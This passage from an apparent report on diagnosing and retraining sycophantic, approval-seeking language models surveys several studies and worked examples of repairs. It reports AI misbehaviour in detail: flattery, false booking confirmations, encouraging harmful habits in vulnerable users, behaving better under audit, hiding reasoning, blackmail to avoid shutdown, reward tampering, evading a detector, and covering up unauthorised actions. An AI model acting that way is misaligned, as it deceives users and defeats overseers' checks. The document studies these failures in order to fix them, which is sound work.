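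Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being audited. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well Petri's conversations pass for real use, and found an average "realism win rate" of 4.6%. Giving Petri system prompts, tools and code from real deployments raised this to 32.8%. How often models cheated on the tasks did not change significantly, so in this case the lack of realism may not have affected the findings. But a model that tries to please whoever is judging it has a particular reason to behave well in a test.

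Recent audits of production models mostly measure behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Claude Opus 5 and less than in Claude Mythos 5. Under pressure, the model was less honest than other recent Claude models. It more often made claims it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and the harm seemed low. These results could come from a habit of compliance or an aim of gaining approval. Reading the model's reasoning may not show which, because the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

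### What to report before anyone retrains

Retraining changes the evidence, so the auditor should save a copy of the model and write down the findings first. A useful report would include:

- a narrow description of the behaviour, such as agreement with false beliefs about tax, and how often it occurs when the user is wrong, is right or states no belief
- the feedback that training gave on this behaviour, and the grounds for thinking that the feedback was right
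- the effects of suppressing any internal direction or feature as well as strengthening it, including the effects on justified agreement
- the results of the same tests on earlier checkpoints and on models without the suspected aim
- how often the same tools found planted aims in similar models, and how often they raised false alarms
- the explanations that the auditor tested and rejected, and the tools that found nothing

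The auditor's report should also predict what retraining will do. In the worked example, if the model has a habit of agreeing with users outside medicine, retraining it on cases where users are mistaken about several other subjects should reduce false agreement even in subjects those cases leave out. If the model aims to gain approval, it may instead learn which subjects raters check and keep agreeing elsewhere. The auditor should keep some subjects and internal measurements out of the retraining so that the company can use them to check which prediction was right.

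## Retraining a model that has learned to please its raters

An audit can reveal that a model aims to please its raters, but removing that aim takes further training. Adding correct ratings of the same kind may not help, because a model that pleases its raters already earns good ratings. The new training has to include cases where pleasing the user and doing the task well lead to different answers. Even then, the model may improve only on cases like those, so the main test of any retraining is how far its effects extend beyond the training examples.

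### Making the user's opinion uninformative

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed an early repair in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They found that larger versions of Google's PaLM models followed users' opinions more than smaller ones did, and that training the models to follow instructions increased this tendency. The models even agreed with false sums they otherwise rejected when the user endorsed those sums.

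They built the retraining data from public language tasks with known answers. To each task they added a user with a randomly chosen opinion about the answer, so agreeing with the user was no longer a reliable way to be right. They left out examples whose answers the model did not already know, since these could have taught it to guess, and mixed the rest with ordinary instruction data. This method addresses goal failures like the earlier example, in which the users in training were nearly always right.

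The repair does not work on every model. O'Brien and colleagues repeated it on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, using benchmarks that offer a sycophantic answer and a neutral one. On questions about language-processing research, the 2-billion-parameter model went from choosing the sycophantic answer 91% of the time to 49%, about what random choice would give. On philosophy questions, the rate fell only from 90% to 80%. The 9-billion-parameter model still chose the sycophantic answer about 99% of the time on both subjects.

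### Training for the same answer with and without an opinion

Consistency training needs no answer key, because the model's own answer to a neutral question serves as the target. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. One, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced earlier, trains the model's written output.

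1. The model answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two options.
2. The developer adds a sentence in which the user says they like the wrong option.
3. Training makes the model more likely to give its original answer to the altered question.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activations instead. It minimizes

average of ‖h(question with opinion) − h(plain question)‖²

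where h stands for the activations at one layer and one position in the text. The average covers all layers and the stretch of text at the end that both questions share. The activations for the plain question come from the original model and stay fixed.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the plain question into the model while it read the altered one. Gemma 2 2B then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copied activations. ACT, which is meant to build the same change into the model's weights, reached 64%. Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well, and BCT did so without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo usually gave worse results, which supports using the model's own answers.

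The improvement carried over to new questions, since the training questions came from three datasets and the test questions from a fourth. But the test applied the same kind of pressure as the training. In both, a user named a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The test did not cover flattery or personal advice.

The training examples could also teach a model to reject whatever the user suggests. The user always preferred a wrong option, so this rule would fit most of the examples. The tests would not have revealed the problem, because the user in them suggested either a wrong answer or nothing. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much. A developer could add examples in which the user suggests the right answer.

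#### When consistency makes sycophancy worse

Consistency training is riskier on a model that is already sycophantic. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, created such models by training them to check users' answers to greatest common divisor problems. In training, the users' answers were always right and the models always confirmed them. The models later confirmed wrong answers too, so this was a goal failure.

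ACT then raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average but reduced it in 7 of 20 runs, so its effect could be due to chance. Both methods cut reward hacking by about 50 points in other models, which suggests that sycophancy responds to them differently than reward hacking does.

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with the earlier study to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models that usually gave sound answers to plain questions, so training spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani's models, which were deliberately made sycophantic, often gave bad answers even to plain questions, and training spread those. This can't be the whole explanation, because the example of a plain question in their paper asks for a common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with. Africa and Mani also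 found that sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Consistency training may reinforce a behaviour more easily when it hardly varies.

Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but had almost no net effect in the instruction-tuned versions, so earlier training seems to offer some protection. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training and testing for it again afterward.

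The company in the worked example could reasonably try BCT on its doctor-trained model, which answers 95% of tax questions correctly when the user states no belief. It could check those answers and use only the correct ones as training targets. Advice about a quarrel is harder to handle this way because the user's account of the quarrel is the question, so the company can't remove the user's opinion and leave a neutral question.

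### Retraining only some neurons

If a small part of a model produces most of its sycophancy, retraining only that part might leave its other abilities unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the roughly 3% of neurons that their probe had linked to sycophancy. To make training data, they had Google's Gemini answer questions with and without a false belief written into the prompt, and paired the sound answers with the prompts that contained the false beliefs. During training, they used a mask to block changes to all the other neurons and a penalty to limit drift from the model's original outputs.

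The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer. It includes results for an earlier method that retrains 48 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words.

| Model and training | Language-processing research | Philosophy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 91.3% | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| 48 attention heads retrained | 89.8% | 90.4% | 50.1% |
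| Selected neurons retrained | 50.0% | 50.2% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 98.6% | 98.7% | 74.2% |
| 48 attention heads retrained | 98.7% | 99.3% | 74.0% |
| Selected neurons retrained | 83.4% | 60.8% | 86.1% |

Retraining the selected neurons greatly reduced sycophancy about philosophy but increased sycophancy about politics, by 29 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. The paper's text describes a decrease on all three benchmarks, but its figures contradict this. Both models also became more likely to accept delusional statements. Changing a few neurons can evidently have wide effects, including harmful ones.

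It is also unclear how much the choice of neurons mattered. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same pattern of results when they retrained a very different set of neurons, chosen by their simpler probe. They did not try retraining an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which would show whether the selection helped at all. They also did not test long conversations.

### Penalizing signs of sycophancy

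The 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, mentioned earlier, put a detector into the reward. They trained a linear probe to recognize sycophancy from a reward model's activations, then used its score as a penalty:

new reward = original reward − λ × probe score

This resembles the agreement penalty described earlier, except that the detector uses the reward model's activations instead of the reply. Generating several replies and keeping the one that scored highest on the new reward reduced sycophancy in several open models, according to O'Brien and colleagues' summary.

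Selecting replies does not change the assistant, so this result does not show what a model would learn from training on the new reward. It might learn to evade the probe, as the apple-collecting agent evaded its tampering detector. A developer could watch for this by training another probe on different examples and keeping it out of the reward. If the probe used in the reward shows a large improvement and the other does not, the model has probably learned to avoid detection.

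The probe's training examples also need to include justified agreement, so that the penalty does not teach the model to argue with people who are right.

### Teaching reasons and principles

All the methods described so far train a model to behave differently or penalize it for behaving badly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model generalizes better if training also explains why one action is better than another. They wanted to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something seriously wrong in a fictional dilemma, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They did not measure sycophancy, but they compared training methods on unfamiliar cases more thoroughly than the sycophancy studies did.

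Researchers first tried the obvious approach, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas much like the ones in the test. In every example, the assistant declined to do wrong. They then changed what the responses contained.

| Added training data | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss the ethics | about 3% |
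| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite of the responses | 19% |

Showing the model 10,000 examples of the right behaviour had only a small effect. Responses that also explained the decision worked much better. The researchers got these responses by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to be open and to respect norms, and removed the instructions before training.

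The advice data looks very different from the test. In it, a user describes an ethical problem and the assistant helps them think it through, without facing a dilemma or using any tools itself. Training on this data worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, though the advice set was about one twenty-eighth the size. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Skipping this step removed most of the benefit.

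The approaches differed even more on a broader automated assessment of other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment on this assessment, where the advice-trained model had the best overall score. A company that trains on its own test can therefore leave the problem unfixed and lose its means of noticing it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. The documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. The models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from chat.

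#### What this might look like for sycophancy

A developer could adapt the advice data so that users ask about their own dilemmas over honesty. A user might ask whether to tell a friend that the friend's business plan has a serious flaw. The assistant would explain why false encouragement could cost the friend money, and how to raise the problem kindly. The developer would then test whether this training made the model more honest about a user's own business plan. Kutasov and colleagues did not run this experiment, but their results make it worth trying.

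Principles would not make up for a faulty reward. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and they do not claim that these would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in settings that encourage it.

### Why good and poor generalization can both be real

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in May 2026 that some training generalizes surprisingly well. But in December, Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

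The two statements are compatible, since most attempts could fail to generalize even though a few carefully built datasets succeed. Kutasov and colleagues' first approach generalized poorly, and they tried many alternatives before arriving at the advice data, which generalized well.

The tests of generalization also covered a limited range. Doing well on a set of dilemmas and an automated assessment does not establish that a model has the same character everywhere. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still had this gap.

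Events since then support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. The training may well have made such behaviour rarer, but it did not prevent it in every new situation the models met.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more direct evidence on sycophancy. AI agents invented training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy. Each agent could search the literature, train a model for about 30 minutes and try to improve its scores on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed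 the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. This is good evidence that retraining can generalize across tests of a well-defined problem. But a learned aim of pleasing raters is harder to define, and may affect behavior in ways that no benchmark covers.

Training away a model's sycophancy can also make it less likely to tamper with its reward, but may not stop it entirely. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks they could cheat on, beginning with agreeing with users' politics. In a small share of later trials, the models rewrote the code that computed their own reward, although training had never included this. Training away the sycophancy made this tampering less common but did not eliminate it, which suggests that the two behaviours share part of their cause.

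### Separating pressure from evidence

Retraining can over-correct a model, so that it resists users who are right. To detect this, a developer has to distinguish users who give a good reason from users who only sound certain. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures the effect of certainty alone. It asks a model the same question twice, each time adding a sentence that favours a different answer, such as "I'm certain" followed by a view or its negation. Neither sentence contains facts or arguments, so the model has no good reason to change its answer.

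For yes-or-no questions, the score is

S = log₁₀ [P(yes when the user suggests yes) / P(yes when the user suggests no)]

where each P is the share of questions that the model answers with "yes". They also add a tiny constant to both shares to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a model says yes 60% of the time when the user suggests yes and 30% when the user suggests no. The ratio is 2, so S is about 0.30. A score of 0 means that the suggestions have no overall effect, and a negative score means that the model tends to contradict the user.

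Six models had mostly positive scores on moral conflicts, comparisons of two answers, and debate questions. More certain wording usually raised the scores. The largest scores came from confident commands, such as telling the model to consider that one answer is certainly right.

Bhalla and Gligorić then told the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. The instruction helped some models, but it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and Claude Haiku 4.5 more likely to contradict the user. It helped least when users sounded most certain. A plain instruction is therefore a poor substitute for retraining, and a developer who adds one should test it on the model they are using.

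Another prompt, with ten worked examples, worked better. In each example, the model considers what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, then what it would say if it ignored the suggestion. Llama's score fell to between 0.06 and 0.07 when users expressed medium or high certainty. But Claude Haiku over-corrected, scoring −0.37 on debate questions when users sounded most certain. At that score, it said yes less than half as often when the user suggested yes as when the user suggested no.

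The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with this prompt by giving it real evidence for or against a claim. It still responded to the evidence, so it had not simply learned to disregard users. They did not report this check for the other models.

These experiments changed prompts rather than the models' weights. Bhalla and Gligorić suggest using the score as a training signal, but warn that a model trained on it might learn to disagree all the time or to hedge. The formula has two other weaknesses as a test of retraining:

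- Opposite errors can cancel. A model that always agrees with users on half the questions and always contradicts them on the other half says yes 50% of the time under either suggestion, so S is 0.
- The score depends on which answer the tester counts. If suggestions move the share of yes answers between 80% and 90%, S is 0.05. The same answers give 0.30 if the tester counts "no", whose share moves between 10% and 20%.

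A developer should therefore calculate the score separately for each kind of question and for both answers.

### Checking a retrained model

Suppose the company in the worked example retrains its doctor-trained model on users who are wrong about tax, law and nutrition, and keeps home repair out of training. The table shows three possible results, with invented figures.

| Test (invented figures) | Before retraining | Broad repair | Narrow repair | Over-correction |
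|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with false beliefs about tax | 27% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Agrees with false beliefs about home repair | 28% | 9% | 26% | 7% |
| Same, after the user repeats the claim for five turns | 45% | 15% | 44% | 9% |
| Rejects true beliefs about home repair | 4% | 4% | 4% | 18% |
| Changes a wrong answer when the user gives good evidence | 90% | 89% | 90% | 55% |

The tax results are identical, so testing only the subjects in the training data would not distinguish a good fix from a bad one. The home-repair results show which fix is narrow. The model with the narrow fix may have learned which subjects raters check, as the auditor predicted for a model that aims to gain approval, or it may have learned facts about tax but nothing about how to treat users. Repeating the belief-changing test from the audit would help distinguish these two explanations.

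The over-corrected model looks best if the company tests it only on users who are wrong, but it could be the worst in ordinary use. If users are right in 900 of 1,000 conversations about home repair, the original model wrongly agrees in 28 and wrongly disagrees in 36, or 64 errors in total. The over-corrected model wrongly agrees in only 7 but wrongly disagrees in 162, or 169 in total. Some errors matter more than others, so a company might accept a few more unnecessary objections to prevent one dangerous agreement, but it has to measure both kinds of error to make that choice.

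Long conversations need their own tests because most of the evidence on retraining comes from single messages. Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy test and SWAY both use one question at a time. Bhalla and Gligorić cite a 2025 benchmark by Hong and colleagues in which models still commonly gave in to sustained pressure. A useful test would have the user repeat a false claim over several turns and grow more annoyed without adding information. In a matching conversation, the user would give a good reason on the last turn. A successfully retrained model would hold its position in the first conversation and change it in the second.

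Reading the model's explanations is a weaker check than it used to be. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A retrained model could give principled explanations while still silently working out what the rater wants to hear. The internal measurements that the auditor kept out of retraining can help, if the auditor first confirms they still work on the retrained model.

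The company should also repeat all these tests after any later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and examples lasted through reinforcement learning, but the training tasks also encouraged harmless behaviour. Anthropic notes that the study of automated researchers did not test whether improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Training on users' ratings again would be an especially hard test because it could directly reward the flattery the company had just removed.

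## When the remedy does not fit the failure, and when remedies conflict

A remedy can work as intended and still leave the problem in place when it acts on a different part of training from the one at fault. This happened twice when Williams and colleagues tried to repair models they had trained on simulated users' ratings.

### Four settings and a vulnerable minority

They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. The AI models that played the users scored each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the top-scoring sixteenth of the conversations served as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

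| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Struggles with a habit such as gambling or drug use, and wants permission to continue | Encourage the habit and leave out the harm |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user cannot see it | Report a booking that never happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, and rates later replies higher after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
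| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. It also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The type of failure differs by setting. In therapy and politics, users reward agreement with something they already want or believe, which is closest to an objective failure. In booking, the model hides a fact that would have changed the rating, which is a channel failure. The advice setting is also a channel failure, because the model changes what users do, which affects how they feel when they rate it.

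In the therapy-setting experiment described earlier, the model learned to target the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background notes described them as easily led, but the model did not need such an obvious cue. In a version where half the users were vulnerable, it learned faster when the groups differed only in favourite colour. When even the opening messages were identical, it used the conversation to tell users apart and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others.

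### Two repairs that missed the fault

The first repair mixed safety data into every round of training. This data came from two public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless replies. Even when it made up 75% of the training examples, it barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting.

The fault here was in the users' ratings, which kept rewarding encouragement in every round. Safety data would better suit a model that had forgotten how to reply safely. A model trained on both the ratings and the safety data can fit them by behaving well on prompts like those in the safety data and badly with users who reward bad behavior.

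The repair also made the harm harder to find. Williams and colleagues tested their models on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxic language benchmark. Training on user ratings often had no effect on the scores, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the model still encouraged harmful habits. A company that relied on these benchmarks would have concluded that the repair had worked.

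The second repair used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to flag harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions. Three discarded the flagged conversations, and one of these three gave the judge a written list of principles. The fourth used the flagged conversations as examples of what not to do. No version worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to report false bookings, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deception, but it affected only the conversations it flagged. Users still rated the rest without seeing the failure, so the model still got better ratings by hiding it than by admitting it.

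A rater with access to the tool records would have been a better match. That rater would also have needed to recognize steering, which the judge often missed. In the booking and advice settings, problematic behaviour was still common in the conversations that passed the filter. In therapy and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be harmful from borderline ones that the judge let through.

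### What has happened with real users

Meta has trained a commercial chatbot on real users' ratings, which Williams and colleagues did not do, partly for ethical reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when Meta AI users would mark a reply with a heart. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

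| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. Its tone also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

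This confirms that real ratings can teach a model to seek approval at the expense of helpfulness. The behaviour was much milder than in the simulations, perhaps because the other rewards limited it. But the comparison relied on average scores and reaction rates, which would not show whether a model treated a small group of users differently.

Such groups exist. In the study of Claude conversations described earlier, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as several personal crises at once, in about one in 300 conversations. The potential for disempowerment was more common when users were vulnerable. When the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, it was usually by validating them, often at the user's request, and rarely by inventing facts. This pattern is closer to the therapy setting than the booking one. The study cannot show that training on ratings caused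 it.

Random sampling can easily miss a failure that affects one user in 300. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of missing the problem if the model misbehaves with 2% of users, but a 72% chance if it misbehaves with one in 300. In the second case, the reviewer would need to read about 900 conversations for a 95% chance of finding an example. Writing test cases about vulnerable users takes much less work than finding them by random sampling.

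Researchers have also begun to test manipulation directly on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants change their beliefs or decisions.

### What simulated users cannot show

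Simulations do not establish how often real users would reward harmful replies, and two comparisons with real people suggest that simulated users predict this poorly.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks, including flight bookings, with an AI agent that also served 31 simulated users. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulated users were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people would object. They also gave higher ratings than people did. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic users.

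A simulated customer may therefore accept a false confirmation that a real one would question. A simulated population might also lack the unusual users who reward the worst behaviour, which would cause the opposite error.

Improvements learned from simulated users may not carry over to people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant with a model told to play a user and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the first assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the second to the untrained one 58% of the time. A repair that works with role-playing models could fail with people in the same way.

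*SimulatorArena* (2025) gave simulated users profiles of real people's knowledge and writing style, which raised the rank correlation with human judgements of assistants from 0.61 to 0.77. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as asking people. They are accurate enough for choosing which repairs to try first, but a company still needs people to confirm that the chosen repair works.

### Where remedies conflict

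Even remedies that match their failures can interfere with one another.

#### An AI helper also influences the rater

An AI helper can supply knowledge that raters lack, but it also creates a new channel of influence, because it can mislead them. If the developer trains the helper on whether raters accept its advice, the training rewards it for being persuasive.

How much this matters depends on what the helper shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked paid raters to check sentences written by Google's Gemini, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and an unaided rater 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

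On those 280 sentences, showing raters only the search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

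The best arrangement used the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise took a majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence. This was right 91.3% of the time, but it may not remain the best arrangement. Once the raters had gained experience, seeing the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the full output with the verdict and a confidence score made them less accurate.

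The results were more encouraging in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people reviewing court cases with an AI assistant generally did better than unaided reviewers or the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few on each requirement they checked.

A developer can manage the conflict by showing raters evidence without a verdict, or by having them record their own judgement before they see the helper's. The developer can also include some cases where the helper is known to be wrong. If raters do worse on these cases with help than without it, the helper is misleading them. The developer should repeat this check as raters gain experience.

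#### Without user ratings, a company knows less about its users

Dropping users' ratings from training prevents the model from gaining by influencing users, but it also removes evidence that annotators cannot supply. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators, who follow written guidelines, may not share ordinary users' priorities. They found that people who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Their return is some evidence of what they want, though it doesn't prove that the chatbot did them good.

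Low ratings can also reveal harm, as they did in Sharma and colleagues' study when users regretted acting on Claude's advice. An annotator who read only the advice would not have known about the regret.

A company can keep collecting ratings without training on them. Outside raters can read the conversations behind unusual clusters of thumbs-down clicks and decide what went wrong. They should not assume that the user was right, because users in the booking setting gave low ratings to honest reports of failure.

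A company that still wants to train on user ratings can restrict when they count. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only if a reply is also very helpful. In an invented example, a useful reply scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, while a needless goodbye scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and hearts a weight of 0.3, the goodbye scores higher overall, by 0.62 to 0.58. If hearts count only when helpfulness is at least 0.6, the goodbye's total falls to 0.35 and the useful reply scores higher. The restriction doesn't help when a reply's helpfulness score is also wrongly high.

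#### A check used in training stops being a check

If a developer trains a model to do well on an audit signal, the signal can improve while the behaviour stays the same, so the signal may no longer be a trustworthy check. The developer should decide before retraining which measurements to keep out of training. Suh and colleagues, for example, used two AI judges to score the assistants during training and three others to compare the finished assistants on a benchmark.

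#### Penalties on agreement can punish correct agreement

An agreement penalty is meant to stop a model from endorsing false beliefs, but it may make the model resist correction. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deferring to a user's false claim is an excessive form of a useful behavior, revising an answer in light of new information.

Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. In half the cases, the suggestion would correct a mistake. Claude Opus 5 seemed far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21% of the time compared with Sonnet's 78%. But Opus also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions not to be sycophantic reduced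 both kinds of deference, even though they mentioned only the user.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared cause inside two small open models. They found the 1,000 weights that most supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from trustworthy sources. When the researchers searched separately for the weights that supported accepting valid corrections, about a third of those they found were also in the first set.

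In another of their experiments, models followed a user's false claim about equally often whether they expected the user or only a private grader to read the answer. Deference on factual questions may therefore have little to do with seeking the user's approval, and a developer who finds it should not assume that the model has learned the goal of pleasing people.

To manage the conflict, a developer can apply the penalty only where an answer key shows that the user is wrong, and reward the model for accepting corrections when the user is right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests whether models accept corrections by taking 1,000 questions that a model has answered wrongly and adding a user who tentatively suggests the right answer. Three models trained with the paper's method accepted between 64.8% and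 79.6% of these corrections, while training models simply to be sceptical led them to reject true information. The developer should report the share of corrections accepted on such a test beside every sycophancy score.

#### Better feedback does not undo earlier training

New ratings change a model only through the replies that raters see. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users, 5,000 newly rated conversations with a representative sample of users will include only about 100 that could correct it. If annotators have the conversations themselves and no annotator resembles the affected users, the set will include no conversations that could correct the misbehavior.

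Behaviour can also spread beyond the setting that taught it. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings when moved to the booking setting. This model had no booking ratings for a developer to repair. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers did not replace the faulty ratings with correct ones and continue training. Anthropic similarly found that training away sycophancy reduced reward tampering without eliminating it.

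The developer can restart from a checkpoint saved before the old ratings, as in the fourth diagnostic test. This discards anything useful the model has learned since then and costs more than continuing from the current model. A short training run from each starting point will show whether restarting improves the result enough to justify the extra cost.

### An order of work

The conflicts affect the order in which a company should act. Rescoring saved replies is cheaper than retraining, and an audit is more useful if the company has set aside its measurements in advance.

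1. Suspend the suspect signal. The company stops training on it but keeps recording it, and saves the current model. It then decides whether to give users an earlier version in the meantime. It should do so if the harm is serious or if users cannot detect it themselves.
2. Test. The company runs the diagnostic tests described earlier and writes down what each possible repair should change. If two diagnoses still fit the results, it looks for a test that separates them before it pays for any training.
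3. Repair the feedback. The company first tries the new guidelines, raters or records on saved replies. It goes on to retraining only if the new ratings favour the right replies, including replies that correctly agree with the user.
4. Retrain. The company chooses between continuing from the current model and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. The more widely the behaviour has spread beyond the cases that raters saw, the stronger the argument for restarting.
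5. Audit with tools kept out of training. If the measurements used in training improve much more than the ones held back, the company returns to step 3 or 4. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough. The models that Williams and colleagues trained almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user.
6. Check on new cases. These should include real people, rare kinds of user and situations where the old behaviour would have been right. If the model fails, the company can add similar cases to the training data, but it then needs fresh ones for the next check.

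### A case with a wrong first diagnosis

The figures in this case are invented. An insurance company has an assistant that submits customers' claims through a software tool. The tool fails on 10% of submissions, and customers cannot see its output. After the company has trained the assistant on customers' thumbs-up ratings for several months, customers complain that it confirmed claims that never went through. The company tests the assistant on 400 failed submissions and finds that it falsely confirms 30% of them, compared with 4% for the checkpoint from before this training.

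The company stops training on the ratings. It also returns everyone to the earlier checkpoint, because a customer who believes a false confirmation may miss a deadline.

The company then shows outside raters pairs of replies to failed submissions. In each pair, one reply admits the failure and the other confirms the claim. The raters see only the chat and follow a guideline to choose the more helpful reply. They choose the false confirmation 70% of the time. Since these raters took no part in the conversations and still prefer the bad reply, the company diagnoses an objective failure. It decides that the word "helpful" must be encouraging raters to put reassurance ahead of honesty, and changes the guideline so that raters choose the more honest reply. It predicts that false confirmations will fall below 10%, and retrains the model without first trying the new guideline on the saved pairs.

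False confirmations fall only to 27%. With 400 test cases for each model, chance alone could produce a difference of about six points, so the company has no good evidence that the repair had any effect. Because its prediction failed, the company goes back to the saved pairs.

| What the raters saw (invented figures) | Guideline | Chose the false confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Pick the more helpful reply | 70% |
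| Chat only | Pick the more honest reply | 66% |
| Chat and tool records | Pick the more helpful reply | 8% |

The original guideline was adequate, since raters nearly always chose the honest reply when they knew that the submission had failed. Raters who did not know this could not tell which reply was honest, which makes this a channel failure. The first test missed it because the outside raters, like the customers, did not know that the submission had failed.

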